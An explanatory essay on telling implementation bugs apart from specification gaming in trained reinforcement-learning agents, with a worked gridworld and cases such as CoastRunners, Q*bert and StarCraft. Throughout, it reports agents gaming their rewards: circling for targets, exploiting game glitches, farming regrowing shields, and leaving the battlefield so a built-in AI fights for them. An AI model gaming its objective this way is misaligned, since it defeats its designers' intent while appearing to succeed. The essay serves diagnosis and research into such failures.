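# Telling implementation bugs from specification gaming when a trained agent behaves strangely

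## Where an agent's behaviour can part from its designer's intention

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Trained agents often do strange things. The cause may be a programming mistake, a flaw in the simulated world, or a reward that the designers chose badly but programmed exactly as they had planned. These causes can produce the same behaviour, but they need very different repairs and have different implications for the next agent.

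An agent acts in an environment, usually a simulation. At every step it receives an observation, picks an action and gets back a number called the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about AI systems that surprised their makers, gives the example of a household robot that earns a positive reward for moving a mug closer to the sink and a negative one for breaking it. The agent picks its actions using a rule called its policy, which is now almost always a neural network. Training runs the policy repeatedly and adjusts the network so that actions that led to high reward become more likely.

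What training tries to raise is the return: the total reward that a policy collects over an episode (one run of the task from start to finish), with later rewards discounted. If the rewards are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, the return is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) uses the standard formal model, the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that a given action leads from one state to another, a reward function, a discount factor γ and a starting state. It does not include what the designer wanted the agent to do. The discount factor reduces the weight of later rewards, so with γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the total, called the return. An optimal policy is one whose expected return is at least as high as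 any other policy's.

### From intention to behaviour

The intended objective is what the designers want the agent to do, and it is mostly unwritten. Training needs a number, so they define a reward or score on paper (the written objective), and somebody then programs it. The coded objective is the reward or score that the running software computes, which may differ from the written objective. When a language model trains on coding or mathematics, that score often comes from a grader, which is a program, a test suite or another model that decides whether an output counts as correct.

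Only the coded objective reaches the learning algorithm. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the policy optimises "the reward actually implemented" and advises logging measures of the real task separately from the training reward.

The coded objective rewards events in the environment, so the environment comes next in the chain. The learning algorithm follows, turning experience in that environment into a policy. The policy is the last link, and it may end up acting in situations that training never contained. *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, a brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a shorter chain with three levels: the task the designer wants done, the proxy objective the designer specifies, and what the system actually does. Separating the objective on paper from the objective in code, and the environment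 from both, is more complicated but worthwhile, because a different mistake can enter at each step.

### A fault for each link

Suppose a company trains a robot mower in simulation and wants two things from it, short grass and intact flowerbeds.

An objective is misspecified when it rewards unwanted behaviour even though the programmers coded it as written. Suppose the designers give a mower one point for each square metre of cut grass and leave the flowerbeds out of the formula. The mower drives through the tulips because that is the quickest way to the far side. According to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a useful sign of this fault is that the harmful results persist "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data", so more training will not fix it.

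Mechergui and Sreedharan define reward misspecification in terms of a user's expectations, which they express as limits on how often the agent should visit particular states, with later visits counting for less. For example, the user may expect the agent never to visit the flowerbed and to visit the long grass often. A reward that satisfies these expectations in the user's picture of the task is misspecified if at least one optimal policy in the agent's real environment breaks at least one of the limits.

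A designer who knows what outcome is wanted can still misspecify the objective because of a false belief about the environment. In one example, there are two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. A supervisor who has the switches mixed up rewards pressing the wrong one. It can be proved that no better reward was available to this supervisor, because any reward that looks right to someone with that belief sends the agent to the unsafe state.

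An implementation bug is a mistake that makes software differ from what its programmers meant to write. If the design subtracts ten points for every flowerbed the mower enters, but a programmer types a plus instead of a minus, the mower learns to flatten tulips. To an observer, this mower and the previous one look much alike. Bugs can also corrupt the observations the policy receives, the simulated physics or the learning algorithm, so calling something a bug does not identify which link failed.

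A simulator exploit is behaviour that earns reward only through a flaw in the simulated environment. The mower learns to jam a wheel into one corner of the simulated fence, which makes the physics engine fling it across the lawn and credit it with every metre of grass it passes over. Dharna and colleagues report that agents in a StarCraft benchmark broke their simulator. The flaw behind an exploit may itself be a bug, if the simulator's developers meant the fence to behave like a fence, or a simplification they made on purpose and thought harmless.

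A learning failure is behaviour that scores worse on the coded objective than an available alternative, because training did not find the better one. The mower circles one small patch of grass for the whole episode because it never found the narrow path to the main lawn during training, where it would have earned far more. Comparing the returns of the two behaviours can show that the objective and the simulator are not at fault.

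The last fault, goal misgeneralization, appears when the agent leaves its training conditions. The objective is sound, but the agent learned a different goal that also fit the training data. For example, a robot mower trained on lawns where the long grass always grew in the shade might learn to seek shade. In a garden where only the patio is shaded, it would then stay on the paving stones. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives an early definition, in which an agent keeps its capabilities outside the training distribution but pursues the wrong goal. The paper traces the problem to features of the environment that correlate with reward during training but not afterwards.

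The mower is made up, but the phenomenon has good experimental support. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at the start. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always took a wrong order, the agent followed that too. It avoided obstacles as well as before but accumulated negative reward, even though its observations included past reward and the reward function had only ever rewarded the correct order.

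The researchers' definition of goal misgeneralization sets two conditions. In the new setting, the agent must have the capabilities that the intended goal requires, and its behaviour must be consistent with a different goal. An agent can meet both conditions without having desires or even an internal representation of a goal. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. They do not count this as goal misgeneralization because the agent had lost the capabilities it needed.

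A second experiment by Shah and colleagues shows that the length of training episodes can affect whether an agent behaves as its designer intended. In a small grid game, apples earned a point, collisions with monsters cost a point, and shields gave protection but no reward. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields in 200-step episodes after the monsters were gone, at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not do this.

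In a new garden, the misgeneralizing mower also gets less reward than it could, which makes misgeneralization fairly similar to a learning failure. The practical difference is that a learning failure already reduces reward in training, whereas a misgeneralizing policy does well there, so its training curves don't reveal the problem.

### Verification and validation

Software engineers had names for part of this problem long before anyone trained a neural network to play games. GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*, a textbook extract, credits the engineer Barry Boehm with two questions from 1984: "am I building the right product?" for validation and "am I building the product right?" for verification. NASA's *IV&V Overview* (independent verification and validation) defines verification as determining whether the software of a given development phase fulfils the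 requirements for that phase, and validation as checking that it meets the needs of the mission and the customer.

The mower with the stray plus sign fails verification, and a reviewer can find the mistake by comparing the code with the design, without judging whether the design is right. The mower whose designers forgot the flowerbeds passes verification but fails validation, and code review won't catch the problem unless the reviewer also questions the design. A simulator flaw is a verification failure if the simulator violates its own requirements, and a validation failure if no requirement covered the case.

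The last two faults fit less well, because nobody wrote the policy. One can stretch the first question to ask whether the trained policy performs well on the coded objective, which would expose a learning failure. Whether the training lawns resembled real gardens is closer to a validation question, though that is also a stretch.

The distinction also weakens when the reward is itself a trained model, because the reward can be wrong even if its code has no bugs in the ordinary sense. Designers fit such a model to human judgements instead of writing a formula for the reward, so a reviewer has no formula to check the code against. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, write that the model can miss the designer's preferences because the human feedback is inaccurate or because the model generalises badly from it. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem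 from a Deep Learning Perspective*, point to language models that produced text which scored very highly under the learned reward but badly with human raters.

### Whether a bug counts as specification gaming

Specification gaming, which many researchers call reward hacking, means scoring well on the objective as given while defeating its purpose. A learning failure does not qualify, because the agent scores badly. If "as given" refers to the objective in the running code, then a misspecified objective, a bug in the reward and a flawed simulator can all produce specification gaming. However, the literature has not quite settled whether the term refers to the objective in the code or the one on paper.

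In the classic example, from 2016, Amodei and colleagues imagine an agent that discovers a buffer overflow in its reward function, so it can get an enormous reward by making the program write past the end of its allotted memory. To the agent, they write, this is "not a bug, but simply how the environment works". That description fits training, because the algorithm reinforces whatever came before a high reward, and no separate signal marks some rewards as mistakes. Amodei and colleagues therefore say that agents can game objective functions "or their implementation".

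Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Their "task specification" includes the training environment as well as the reward, so a simulator bug is part of the specification. They argue that the underlying problem is a "failure of abstraction" rather than the bug itself, because the designers assumed something false about the world they had built, probably without noticing. They compare this to designers of a real traffic system who assume that the routing infrastructure has no security holes, which shows that the same kind of mistake can occur outside simulators.

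*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) defines misspecification as "a mistake made by the designer in implementing the task specification". It uses two terms from Ortega and Maini. The "ideal specification" is what the designer had in mind, and the "design specification" is what ended up in the system. Misspecification is the difference between the two. A reward function can fall short of the ideal because it "might contain bugs" or because it lacks details that the designer never thought of. Ngo and colleagues likewise count bugs in training environments among "subtle misspecifications".

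This usage makes sense for people asking how much harm a designer's mistakes can do, but it is very broad. Kenton and colleagues count even the choice of learning algorithm as part of the specification. In their example, people sometimes interrupt an agent during training. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, converges to a policy that ignores the interruptions, while SARSA, another standard algorithm, does not. By their account, a designer who wants the agent to ignore interruptions and picks SARSA has misspecified the training process. They also list behaviour in unfamiliar conditions as a form of misspecification. The term then covers nearly every fault in the chain, so it no longer helps anyone find the fault. A year later, Shah and colleagues, who included Kenton and Krakovna, took a narrower view and presented goal misgeneralization as something that happens even when the specification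 is correct.

In August 2026, Dharna and colleagues, again including Krakovna, took a middle position, dividing reward hacking into two overlapping kinds. In the first, the reward is flawed, and the agent maximises it in a way that is valid under the scoring rules but goes against their purpose. In the second, the reward may be reasonable, but glitches or omissions in the environment let the agent bypass the challenge. They call the boundary "necessarily fuzzy" because the reward and the environment's constraints jointly specify the task. They concede that one of their anecdotes could have gone in either group, since the researchers involved fixed the problem by changing both the reward and the environment.

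*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) draws an older, different distinction. Reward gaming exploits a misspecification in the reward function, while reward tampering interferes with the process that computes the reward. Under this scheme, the buffer overflow would presumably count as tampering and the stray plus sign as gaming.

Much of the disagreement over whether strange behaviour is a bug or specification gaming is about labels. For example, a robot mower's design may subtract ten points for each flowerbed it flattens, while a bug in the code adds ten instead. Flattening flowerbeds then scores well under the coded objective but badly under the written one, so the mower has gamed the code but not the design. "Specification gaming" describes how the behaviour relates to the designer's purpose, while "implementation bug" describes how the opening for it arose. Both terms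 can apply to the same incident, and a report that mentions only specification gaming omits the cause, which an engineer would need to know.

### What the cause changes

Amodei and colleagues helped popularise the idea that a bug is, to the agent, just another part of its environment, but they still propose a separate remedy for bugs. They write that very careful engineering might prevent some kinds of reward hacking, such as exploiting a buffer overflow, and they suggest formal verification, practical testing, and a sandbox that isolates the agent from its reward signal. These measures would not help with a mower whose reward formula omits the flowerbeds, because its designers would need to change the formula itself. Dharna and colleagues also distinguish between revising the reward and modifying the environment.

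A learning failure calls for better training or a better algorithm, and a designer who misreads the cause and rewrites the reward changes a part that was working. Misgeneralization calls for more varied training situations, which the 100-step episodes provided in the shield game. A standard improvement can make misgeneralization worse. Ngo and colleagues describe a policy that plans with two learned models, one that predicts the consequences of its actions and one that predicts the reward. If the policy is merely incompetent in new surroundings, improving the model of consequences should help. If the reward model has a systematic bias, the same improvement lets the policy plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

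The cause of strange behaviour also affects what to expect from a stronger successor. Krakovna and colleagues observe that a very good learning algorithm might find an intricate, unintended solution to a slightly misspecified task where a poorer algorithm would miss it. Misspecified objectives and flawed simulators should therefore cause more trouble as agents improve. Learning failures should cause less, because a better learner is more likely to find the policy that the earlier one missed. Someone who confuses the two may expect a problem to shrink when it is more likely to grow, or the reverse.

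We can learn less about future agents from a single corrected typing error than from a case of specification gaming, but "it was only a bug" is less reassuring than it sounds. Amodei and colleagues note that bugs become much more likely as a program grows more complex, and they expect viable hacks to become much more likely as the agent and its available strategies do.

Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent finding a loophole is a good sign for researchers who only want to know how well an algorithm pursues a given objective. It is a problem for people who want the agent to do the intended task, such as stacking blocks or mowing a lawn.

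These causes can also combine. If the designers correct the plus sign in the mower's code, the tulips may survive, but the mower will drive up and down one strip of fast-growing grass, because their reward is for cutting grass and doesn't require it to mow the whole lawn.

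## A gridworld in which the same behaviour has opposite causes

In a very small environment, a computer can calculate the optimal policy exactly, so anyone can compare it with the policy the agent learned. In July 2026 the developers of a browser-based tool for teaching reinforcement learning published an experiment of this kind. When they changed one number in the reward, the agent began to walk into a pit. At one value the cause was a learning failure, and at a higher value it was a misspecified objective. The developers admit that they initially mistook the learning failure for reward hacking.

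### The grid and the two edits

The world is a five-by-five grid with walls, pits and a goal. The agent loses 0.1 points for each ordinary move and gains 10 for reaching the goal. The episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or falls into a pit. The discount factor is 0.95. The shortest route from the start to the goal takes eight moves, and the nearest pit is four moves away.

The agent learns by Q-learning, which keeps a table with one entry for every combination of square and move. Each entry estimates the return from making that move and then acting as well as possible. After every move, the algorithm shifts the entry part of the way towards

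reward just received + 0.95 × (highest entry for the next square)

During training, the agent picks a random move 30% of the time so that it keeps trying alternatives, and otherwise makes the move with the highest entry. The developers trained it for 600 episodes at each setting and repeated this with 10 random seeds, which are starting points for the random choices.

The trained agent ended in a pit with all 10 seeds when they set the pit's reward to +5, and again when they set it to +20. They then ran value iteration, which uses full knowledge of the rules to apply a similar formula to every square until the numbers stop changing, on both versions. It gives the optimal policy whether or not any agent would find it.

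### Working out the returns

These returns are easy to check by hand. The last move of an episode earns the goal or pit reward and carries no step cost, so the route to the goal has seven moves at −0.1 followed by 10 points:

10 × 0.95⁷ − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁶) = 6.983 − 0.603 = 6.38

The route to the pit has three moves at −0.1 followed by the pit's reward, R:

R × 0.95³ − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) = 0.8574R − 0.2853

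With R = 5 this comes to about 4.00, which is less than 6.38, so the optimal policy still walks to the goal and the agent gives up more than a third of the available return. With R = 20 the pit is worth 16.86, and the optimal policy goes straight into it.

The two routes are worth the same when 0.8574R − 0.2853 = 6.38, which gives R = 7.774. The developers found the same threshold numerically. If R is below the threshold, an agent that walks into the pit has failed to learn the best policy, but if R is above it, the agent has learned the best policy for the reward it was given.

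At +5, every training episode ended in a pit. Q-learning passes value back through the table roughly one square at a time, so the agent has to reach the goal and revisit the squares leading to it many times before the 10 points affect its choices at the start. The pit is closer and ends the episode, which cuts off most attempts to get further. Once the table contains a decent estimate of the pit's value, the agent keeps going back, and its random moves rarely take it all the way to the goal.

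More exploration might fix this. It would not help at +20, because the agent has already found the best policy for that reward.

### Comparing the two returns

The same test works for any agent. It compares the returns of the strange behaviour and the intended behaviour in the same environment under the coded objective. If the intended behaviour scores higher, training missed a better policy, so this is a learning failure (or misgeneralization, if the agent is outside its training conditions). If the strange behaviour scores higher, better training will not remove it, and the designers should look for a misspecified objective, a bug in the reward or a flaw in the simulator.

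In an essay on the difficulties of deep reinforcement learning, Irpan (2018) applied the same criterion, describing reward hacking as a clever solution that earns more reward than the one the designer intended. He thought this was the exception and that agents much more often got stuck in poor local optima, policies that no small change would improve. His example was HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that learned to move forward while lying on its back. His best guess was that it first learned that falling forward earned more than standing still, then that a backflip earned slightly more. By then, he thought, learning to move upside down was easier than learning to get up and run.

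Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that judging a learned reward by the policy trained on it "cannot distinguish" a reward that fails to reflect what users want from training that fails to optimise the reward.

The comparison does not require a trained agent. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes two hypothetical journeys for a self-driving car. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked. The researchers could estimate both returns for nine published reward functions, and seven of these gave a higher return to the journey that ends in a crash.

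The other two functions did badly on a stricter test, in which the researchers calculated how rare crashes would have to be for driving to score as well as not driving. Under all nine functions, a car could crash more often than the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 and still score at least as well as not driving. A reward that ranks one pair of behaviours correctly can therefore still be dangerous.

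For behaviour that has already appeared in training, the same researchers suggest recording it, editing the record as little as possible to remove the undesirable part, and comparing the returns of the two versions. If the original scores higher, there is probably a loophole. They also found that most of the papers whose rewards included extra hints about good driving did not compare policies by their returns, so it was hard to tell whether frequent collisions came from the reward or from imperfect training.

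The discount factor can change which route is optimal. Without discounting, the route to the goal is worth 9.3 and the route to the pit is worth R − 0.3, so the threshold for R rises from 7.774 to 9.6. With a pit reward of 8, the pit is optimal for an agent trained with the 0.95 discount, even though the goal gives a higher total score. Finding out which route training favoured therefore requires the discount factor used in training. The discount is part of the problem if removing it changes which route is optimal.

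### When a learning failure starts with the reward

The +5 result is a learning failure, but the reward is also flawed because it gives the agent 5 points for falling into a pit that it should avoid. The designers could improve exploration, but removing the 5 points would probably be easier.

Part of the problem with this reward is that it is hackable. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) recounts that Skalse and colleagues call a true reward and its proxy (the stand-in that the agent trains on) hackable if the proxy ranks some policy above one that is better under the true reward. If the designer wants to penalise the pit by 10 points, going into the pit has a true return of −8.86. Wandering forever loses 0.1 points per step, which adds up to −2 with discounting, so it is better than the pit. The +5 reward reverses this order, scoring the pit at 4.00 and wandering at −2, so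 it is hackable even though its optimal policy goes to the goal. The return comparison is narrower because it covers only the strange behaviour and the intended one.

A similar trap exists for language models. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) studied policy gradient methods, which directly adjust how likely a model is to produce each output. In their simplified setting, the update for an output is its current probability times the gap between its reward and the average reward. A common but mediocre output can therefore gain probability faster than a rare but excellent one, and the excellent one may become rarer for a while. They prove that this can delay learning for an arbitrarily long time.

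The researchers also simulated this with a reward of 1 for the best output, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for all the others. The policy settled on the mediocre output and stalled. When they cut the mediocre output's reward to −1, the policy moved straight to the best one, even though the new reward was less accurate.

In a more realistic experiment, they trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on prompts that each set two constraints on the answer. One reward gave half a point for each constraint met, and the other gave a full point only for meeting both. When the model already met one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could cause it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could get it to learn both. In other cases, partial credit worked and all-or-nothing failed.

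A model that learned only the easier constraint would score 0.5 when 1 was available. Comparing these returns would correctly identify a learning failure, but changing the reward could still be the best repair. The comparison shows whether a better policy was available under the coded objective, but not why training missed it or which part of the system is easiest to change.

It also cannot rule out a bug in the learning algorithm. Irpan needed six weeks to reproduce a published algorithm because of several software bugs. After he fixed them all, three of his 10 runs on a simple pendulum task still failed, and only the random seed differed between runs. A single failed run is therefore weak evidence of faulty code. A learning failure that recurs with every seed, like the one in the grid, could come from either a bug or a hard problem.

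### A sign error that looks like a bad objective

The developers of the teaching tool did not study implementation bugs, but the effect of one on their grid is easy to calculate. Suppose the designer specifies a reward of −10 for the pit, and a programmer accidentally codes +10. The route to the pit is then worth 0.8574 × 10 − 0.2853, or about 8.29. Reaching the goal is worth only 6.38, so a competent agent should go to the pit.

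As with the +20 pit, the strange behaviour here scores higher under the coded objective, so the two cases can only be separated by recomputing the returns under the written objective. The returns for the +20 edit don't change, because the designer wrote +20. With the sign error, the pit's return falls to −8.86 while the goal's stays at 6.38, so the error is in the code, not the design.

The size of the miscoded reward also matters. If the designer writes −5 and the programmer codes +5, the pit is worth only 4.00 and the goal remains optimal. The software is then identical to the developers' +5 version, so the agent will fall into the trap again. The return comparison would show a learning failure, although the cause is a bug.

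| Pit reward as written | Pit reward as coded | Coded return, pit | Coded return, goal | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | +5 | 4.00 | 6.38 | Learning failure, encouraged by the pit's reward |
| +20 | +20 | 16.86 | 6.38 | Misspecified objective |
| −10 | +10 | 8.29 | 6.38 | Implementation bug |
| −5 | +5 | 4.00 | 6.38 | Implementation bug that leads to a learning failure |

The last two rows are hypothetical calculations. The published experiment covers only the first two.

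This check requires a written objective that is separate from the code. If nobody recorded the intended reward, a −10 that became +10 through a bug looks the same as a +10 the designer chose. If both versions exist, one can also compare them without training anything. Gleave and colleagues developed a distance measure between reward functions for this kind of comparison, and it ignores differences that could never change the optimal policy.

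Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) write in *Correlated Proxies* that maximising the exact negative of the true reward is arguably not reward hacking, because the negative was never a reasonable proxy. That would seem to exclude a sign error that reverses the whole reward, as one did for OpenAI's language model GPT-2 in 2019. Their definition requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward across the situations that some base policy encounters, such as an earlier or human policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a lower true return than the base policy achieved.

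The pit with one flipped sign is a less clear case, because the same bug and the same behaviour can count as reward hacking or not, depending on the base policy. If the base policy never enters a pit, the coded and written rewards match on everything it does, so the correlation is perfect and the trained agent's fall counts as reward hacking. If the base policy is a beginner that falls into pits more often than it reaches the goal, the correlation can be negative, in which case the same fall does not count.

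### When nobody can compute the optimum

Value iteration needs a complete list of states and the exact consequences of every action. These are easy to write down for 25 squares and can be computed for some much larger problems. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, calculated the full structure of 155 benchmark environments, including Atari games, some with more than 100 million states. They included only environments without randomness and shortened some episodes to keep the number of states manageable.

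Their results also show that learning failures are common. PPO, a popular training algorithm, did not find an optimal policy within five million steps in 60 of the 155 environments. These were ordinary benchmarks without a deliberately placed, tempting pit.

A robot with continuously moving joints, or a language model that writes essays, has too many possible states to list, so the intended behaviour needs a stand-in, such as a scripted policy, a recording of a human, or an earlier version of the agent. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, the stand-in was the parked car. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), it was a second trained policy. The researchers trained one agent on a reward model learned from preferences and another on the true reward. The reward model scored the first agent higher than the second, even though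 the first performed badly on the true reward. They concluded that the reward model was at fault and that training had worked.

If a stand-in scores higher than the strange behaviour under the coded objective, a better policy exists and the agent missed it. A lower score is less conclusive, because a more skilful version of the intended behaviour might still score higher than the strange one.

For example, suppose the pit is worth +5 and nobody can run value iteration, so a person demonstrates how to reach the goal. The person gets lost and takes 16 moves instead of eight. This route is worth about 3.56 and the pit is worth 4.00, so we would wrongly conclude that the reward favours the pit. If the person had taken the direct route, worth 6.38, we would correctly conclude that the agent had failed to learn. Before blaming the reward, it can therefore help to look for a better route than the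 one demonstrated, for instance by starting training from the demonstration and seeing whether the agent finds a shorter one.

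## Games and simulators that paid for the wrong thing

In the cases below, unlike in the grid, the researchers had no optimal policy to compare their agents with, so they had to work out the cause from scores, repeated runs and recordings of play.

### CoastRunners

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, most human players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress along the course. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent they trained on this score. It found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

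The written objective was at fault. Clark and Amodei had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, so they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games. The game seems to have worked as designed, and nothing in the account suggests that the targets reappeared by mistake.

The evidence compares the boat's score with the scores of human players, who stand in for the intended behaviour. The boat's 20 percent lead would be fairly weak evidence on its own, because average players may be far from the best possible race. But Clark and Amodei also write that circling scored more than anyone could get by completing the course in the normal way. They don't explain how they worked out that limit. If it is right, more training would not have sent the boat to the finish line.

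Dharna and colleagues point out that the scoring rule did not produce this behaviour by itself. With the targets in slightly different places, or without the lagoon, the agent would probably not have learned to circle. (They describe CoastRunners as part of the Arcade Learning Environment, a standard collection of Atari games, but Clark and Amodei ran it in Universe, OpenAI's own training software.)

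Clark and Amodei suggested learning from human demonstrations, asking people to rate episodes, or inferring a "common sense" reward from many similar games, most of which reward finishing. All three change what the agent learns to value, not the game, which fits their diagnosis. They also noted that an inferred reward could be wrong. An agent trained on many racing games where the penalty for leaving the road is small might wrongly treat leaving the road as minor when the stakes are higher.

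### Q*bert and the blinking platforms

Q*bert is a 1980s arcade game in which the player hops around a pyramid of platforms, changing their colour and avoiding enemies. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used an evolution strategy to train agents on the version for the Atari 2600 home console. In each round, the strategy makes 798 copies of a neural network, adds random noise to each and plays one episode with each copy. It then moves the network towards a weighted average of the 50 highest-scoring copies.

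One trained agent completed the first level and then began to jump from platform to platform, apparently at random. The game did not move on to the second round as it should have. The platforms started to blink, and the score rose to nearly a million before the episode reached its limit of 25,000 steps. The researchers wrote that this happened "for a reason unknown to us".

They then ran the same network 30 times without changing its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), starting each episode with a random number of idle steps, up to 30, to vary the starting conditions. It scored low in 22 of the runs. The average score was 263,242, with a standard deviation of 433,050. Eight scores just under a million and 22 very low ones would produce almost exactly these figures, so the agent probably never scored close to its average. Two other training runs with the same method averaged only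 16,673 and 5,137, so those agents had presumably not found the glitch.

Judging by the 22 low scores, the glitch seems to need fairly precise conditions, but the scores don't show where the fault lies. Other policies in the study were also fragile. The best agent for Breakout, a game about knocking bricks out of a wall with a ball, lost quickly from some starting conditions, even though no bug was involved.

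There were three suspects:

- The game's code for the Atari 2600 might contain a bug from the 1980s, which a faithful emulator (software that imitates the console) would reproduce.
- The emulator might imitate the console incorrectly, in which case nobody with a real console could get the points.
- The training wrapper, the layer of software between the agent and the emulator, might feed the game unusual inputs. It repeated each chosen action for four frames, for instance.

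Warren Davis, who worked on the arcade version, told the BBC that the behaviour "certainly doesn't look right", as quoted in Silicon UK's _‘Evolutionary’ AI Tricks Classic Video Game Q*bert Into Delivering Points Overdrive_. He doubted that it would appear in the arcade version. His comments are good evidence that nobody intended the blinking platforms, but they help less in deciding among the three possible causes, because the arcade game and the console version are different programs.

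Players did more to narrow down the cause. On AtariAge, a forum for fans of old Atari consoles, mckafka99 (2018) started a thread about the glitch on 1 March. One user tried to move after completing the level, couldn't, and wondered whether the emulator was at fault. Another suggested that the glitch might require pushing the joystick in opposite directions at once, which would have suggested a problem in the wrapper. A third thought the researchers' software contained an old version of the Stella emulator.

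A user called FujiSkunk, however, remembered the bug from years of play. When FujiSkunk tugged at the joystick during the end-of-level bonus to get a quick start on the next level, the character would sometimes jump off the bottom of the pyramid, and the next level would begin in radically different colours. FujiSkunk could never trigger this reliably and always died before noticing any extra points.

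On 2 April another user, gsampson35, reported reproducing the glitch on a real console and posted a video. The user copied the agent's route through the level, paused for a split second when the level ended, and then moved. Only the bottom two rows of the pyramid were accessible.

If this report is right, the glitch can occur without the emulator or the wrapper, so the fault is in the game's code. If the glitch requires a split-second pause, that would also explain why the same network could miss it after a different number of idle steps at the start. The only evidence is one user's demonstration and another's memory. Settling the question would require tracing the fault in the program itself. One poster suggested this in April, and another was still asking for a volunteer in August, when the thread ended.

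The same algorithm found a second trick in this game. The agent waited until an enemy was next to it, then jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra one, so it could repeat the cycle indefinitely. FujiSkunk knew a version of this too and said it worked every time. The trick works without any malfunction in the game, so it is more like the lagoon in CoastRunners than the blinking platforms.

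MIT Technology Review covered both tricks under the headline *AI can beat us at games—but sometimes, that's by cheating* (2018), although they need different repairs. Chrabaszcz and colleagues also found an ordinary learning failure in Seaquest, a submarine game, where most agents dived to the bottom and shot left and right until they ran out of oxygen. The researchers described this as a local optimum that was easy to reach but that their algorithm struggled to leave.

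### StarCraft and the regrowing shields

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced a benchmark of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate agent controls each unit on one side and sees only that unit's surroundings, while the game's built-in AI controls the enemy. The intended goal is to win as many battles as possible.

Agents rarely win early in training, so a reward for victory alone gives them little to learn from. The default reward is therefore "shaped", meaning it also gives credit for intermediate steps. Agents earn points for damage to enemy units, plus 10 for each kill and 200 for winning, according to *Grounded Answers for Multi-agent Decision-making Problem through Generative World Model* (2024). The software then scales the total to a maximum of about 20.

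In StarCraft, Protoss units have shields that regrow if they take no new damage. Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that his agents learned to exploit this. Instead of eliminating a Protoss unit when they could, they repeatedly let its shield recover and shot it down again, collecting damage points each time.

Suppose there are five enemies, each with 150 points of health and shield combined. Destroying them all earns 750 points for damage, 50 for kills and 200 for winning, or 1,000 in total. This total is scaled to 20, so every 50 points of damage adds 1 to the reward. If the agents let 50 points of shield regrow and shoot it off again, they gain 1 that they wouldn't get from a quick victory. Five of these cycles earn as much as the kill and victory bonuses together, and a team that farms shields and then wins gets both.

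Discounting weakens the incentive to farm shields. Samvelyan and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, so the victory bonus of 4 shrinks to about 2.4 if the win comes 50 steps later. Farming therefore increases the discounted return only if the shields regrow quickly enough.

By Samvelyan's account, this was a misspecified objective, because the agents received points for damage as the designers had planned. It can show up as an episode reward above the supposed maximum of 20, or as a reward that rises while the win rate does not. *SMAClite* (2023), a lightweight alternative to the benchmark, warns that the reward can exceed 20 because health and shields regenerate. Samvelyan and colleagues recommend the win rate as the main measure. In their published results, the best algorithm won more than 95 percent of test battles in all five easy scenarios, including three against Protoss units,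 so any shield farming that remained there didn't stop the agents from winning.

Dharna and colleagues write that the team patched the exploit, but the public code repository gives some reason for doubt. Ecosyste.ms' *oxwhirl/smac issues and pull requests*, an undated listing, includes a report titled "Bug in Reward function" and a proposed change titled "Prevent positive reward for allowing enemies to heal". Both were still open more than three years after users submitted them.

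The second title is ambiguous. It may refer to the cycle that Samvelyan described, in which agents are rewarded for damaging the same shield repeatedly. It could also mean that the code gave reward when the shield regrew, before anyone shot at it. That would be an implementation bug, since nobody would design a reward that way. Both faults could encourage agents to leave damaged enemies alone, but recording the reward at each step of a battle would distinguish them, because under the second fault the reward would rise while nobody was shooting.

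### Leaving the battlefield

The other StarCraft case comes from Jakob Foerster, one of Samvelyan's co-authors. He told Dharna and colleagues that in the first experiments without reward shaping, the rewards went up and the researchers thought training was going as planned. When they looked at the agents' behaviour, they found that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them. Control then passed to StarCraft's built-in AI, a fairly competent player, which fought the battle for them.

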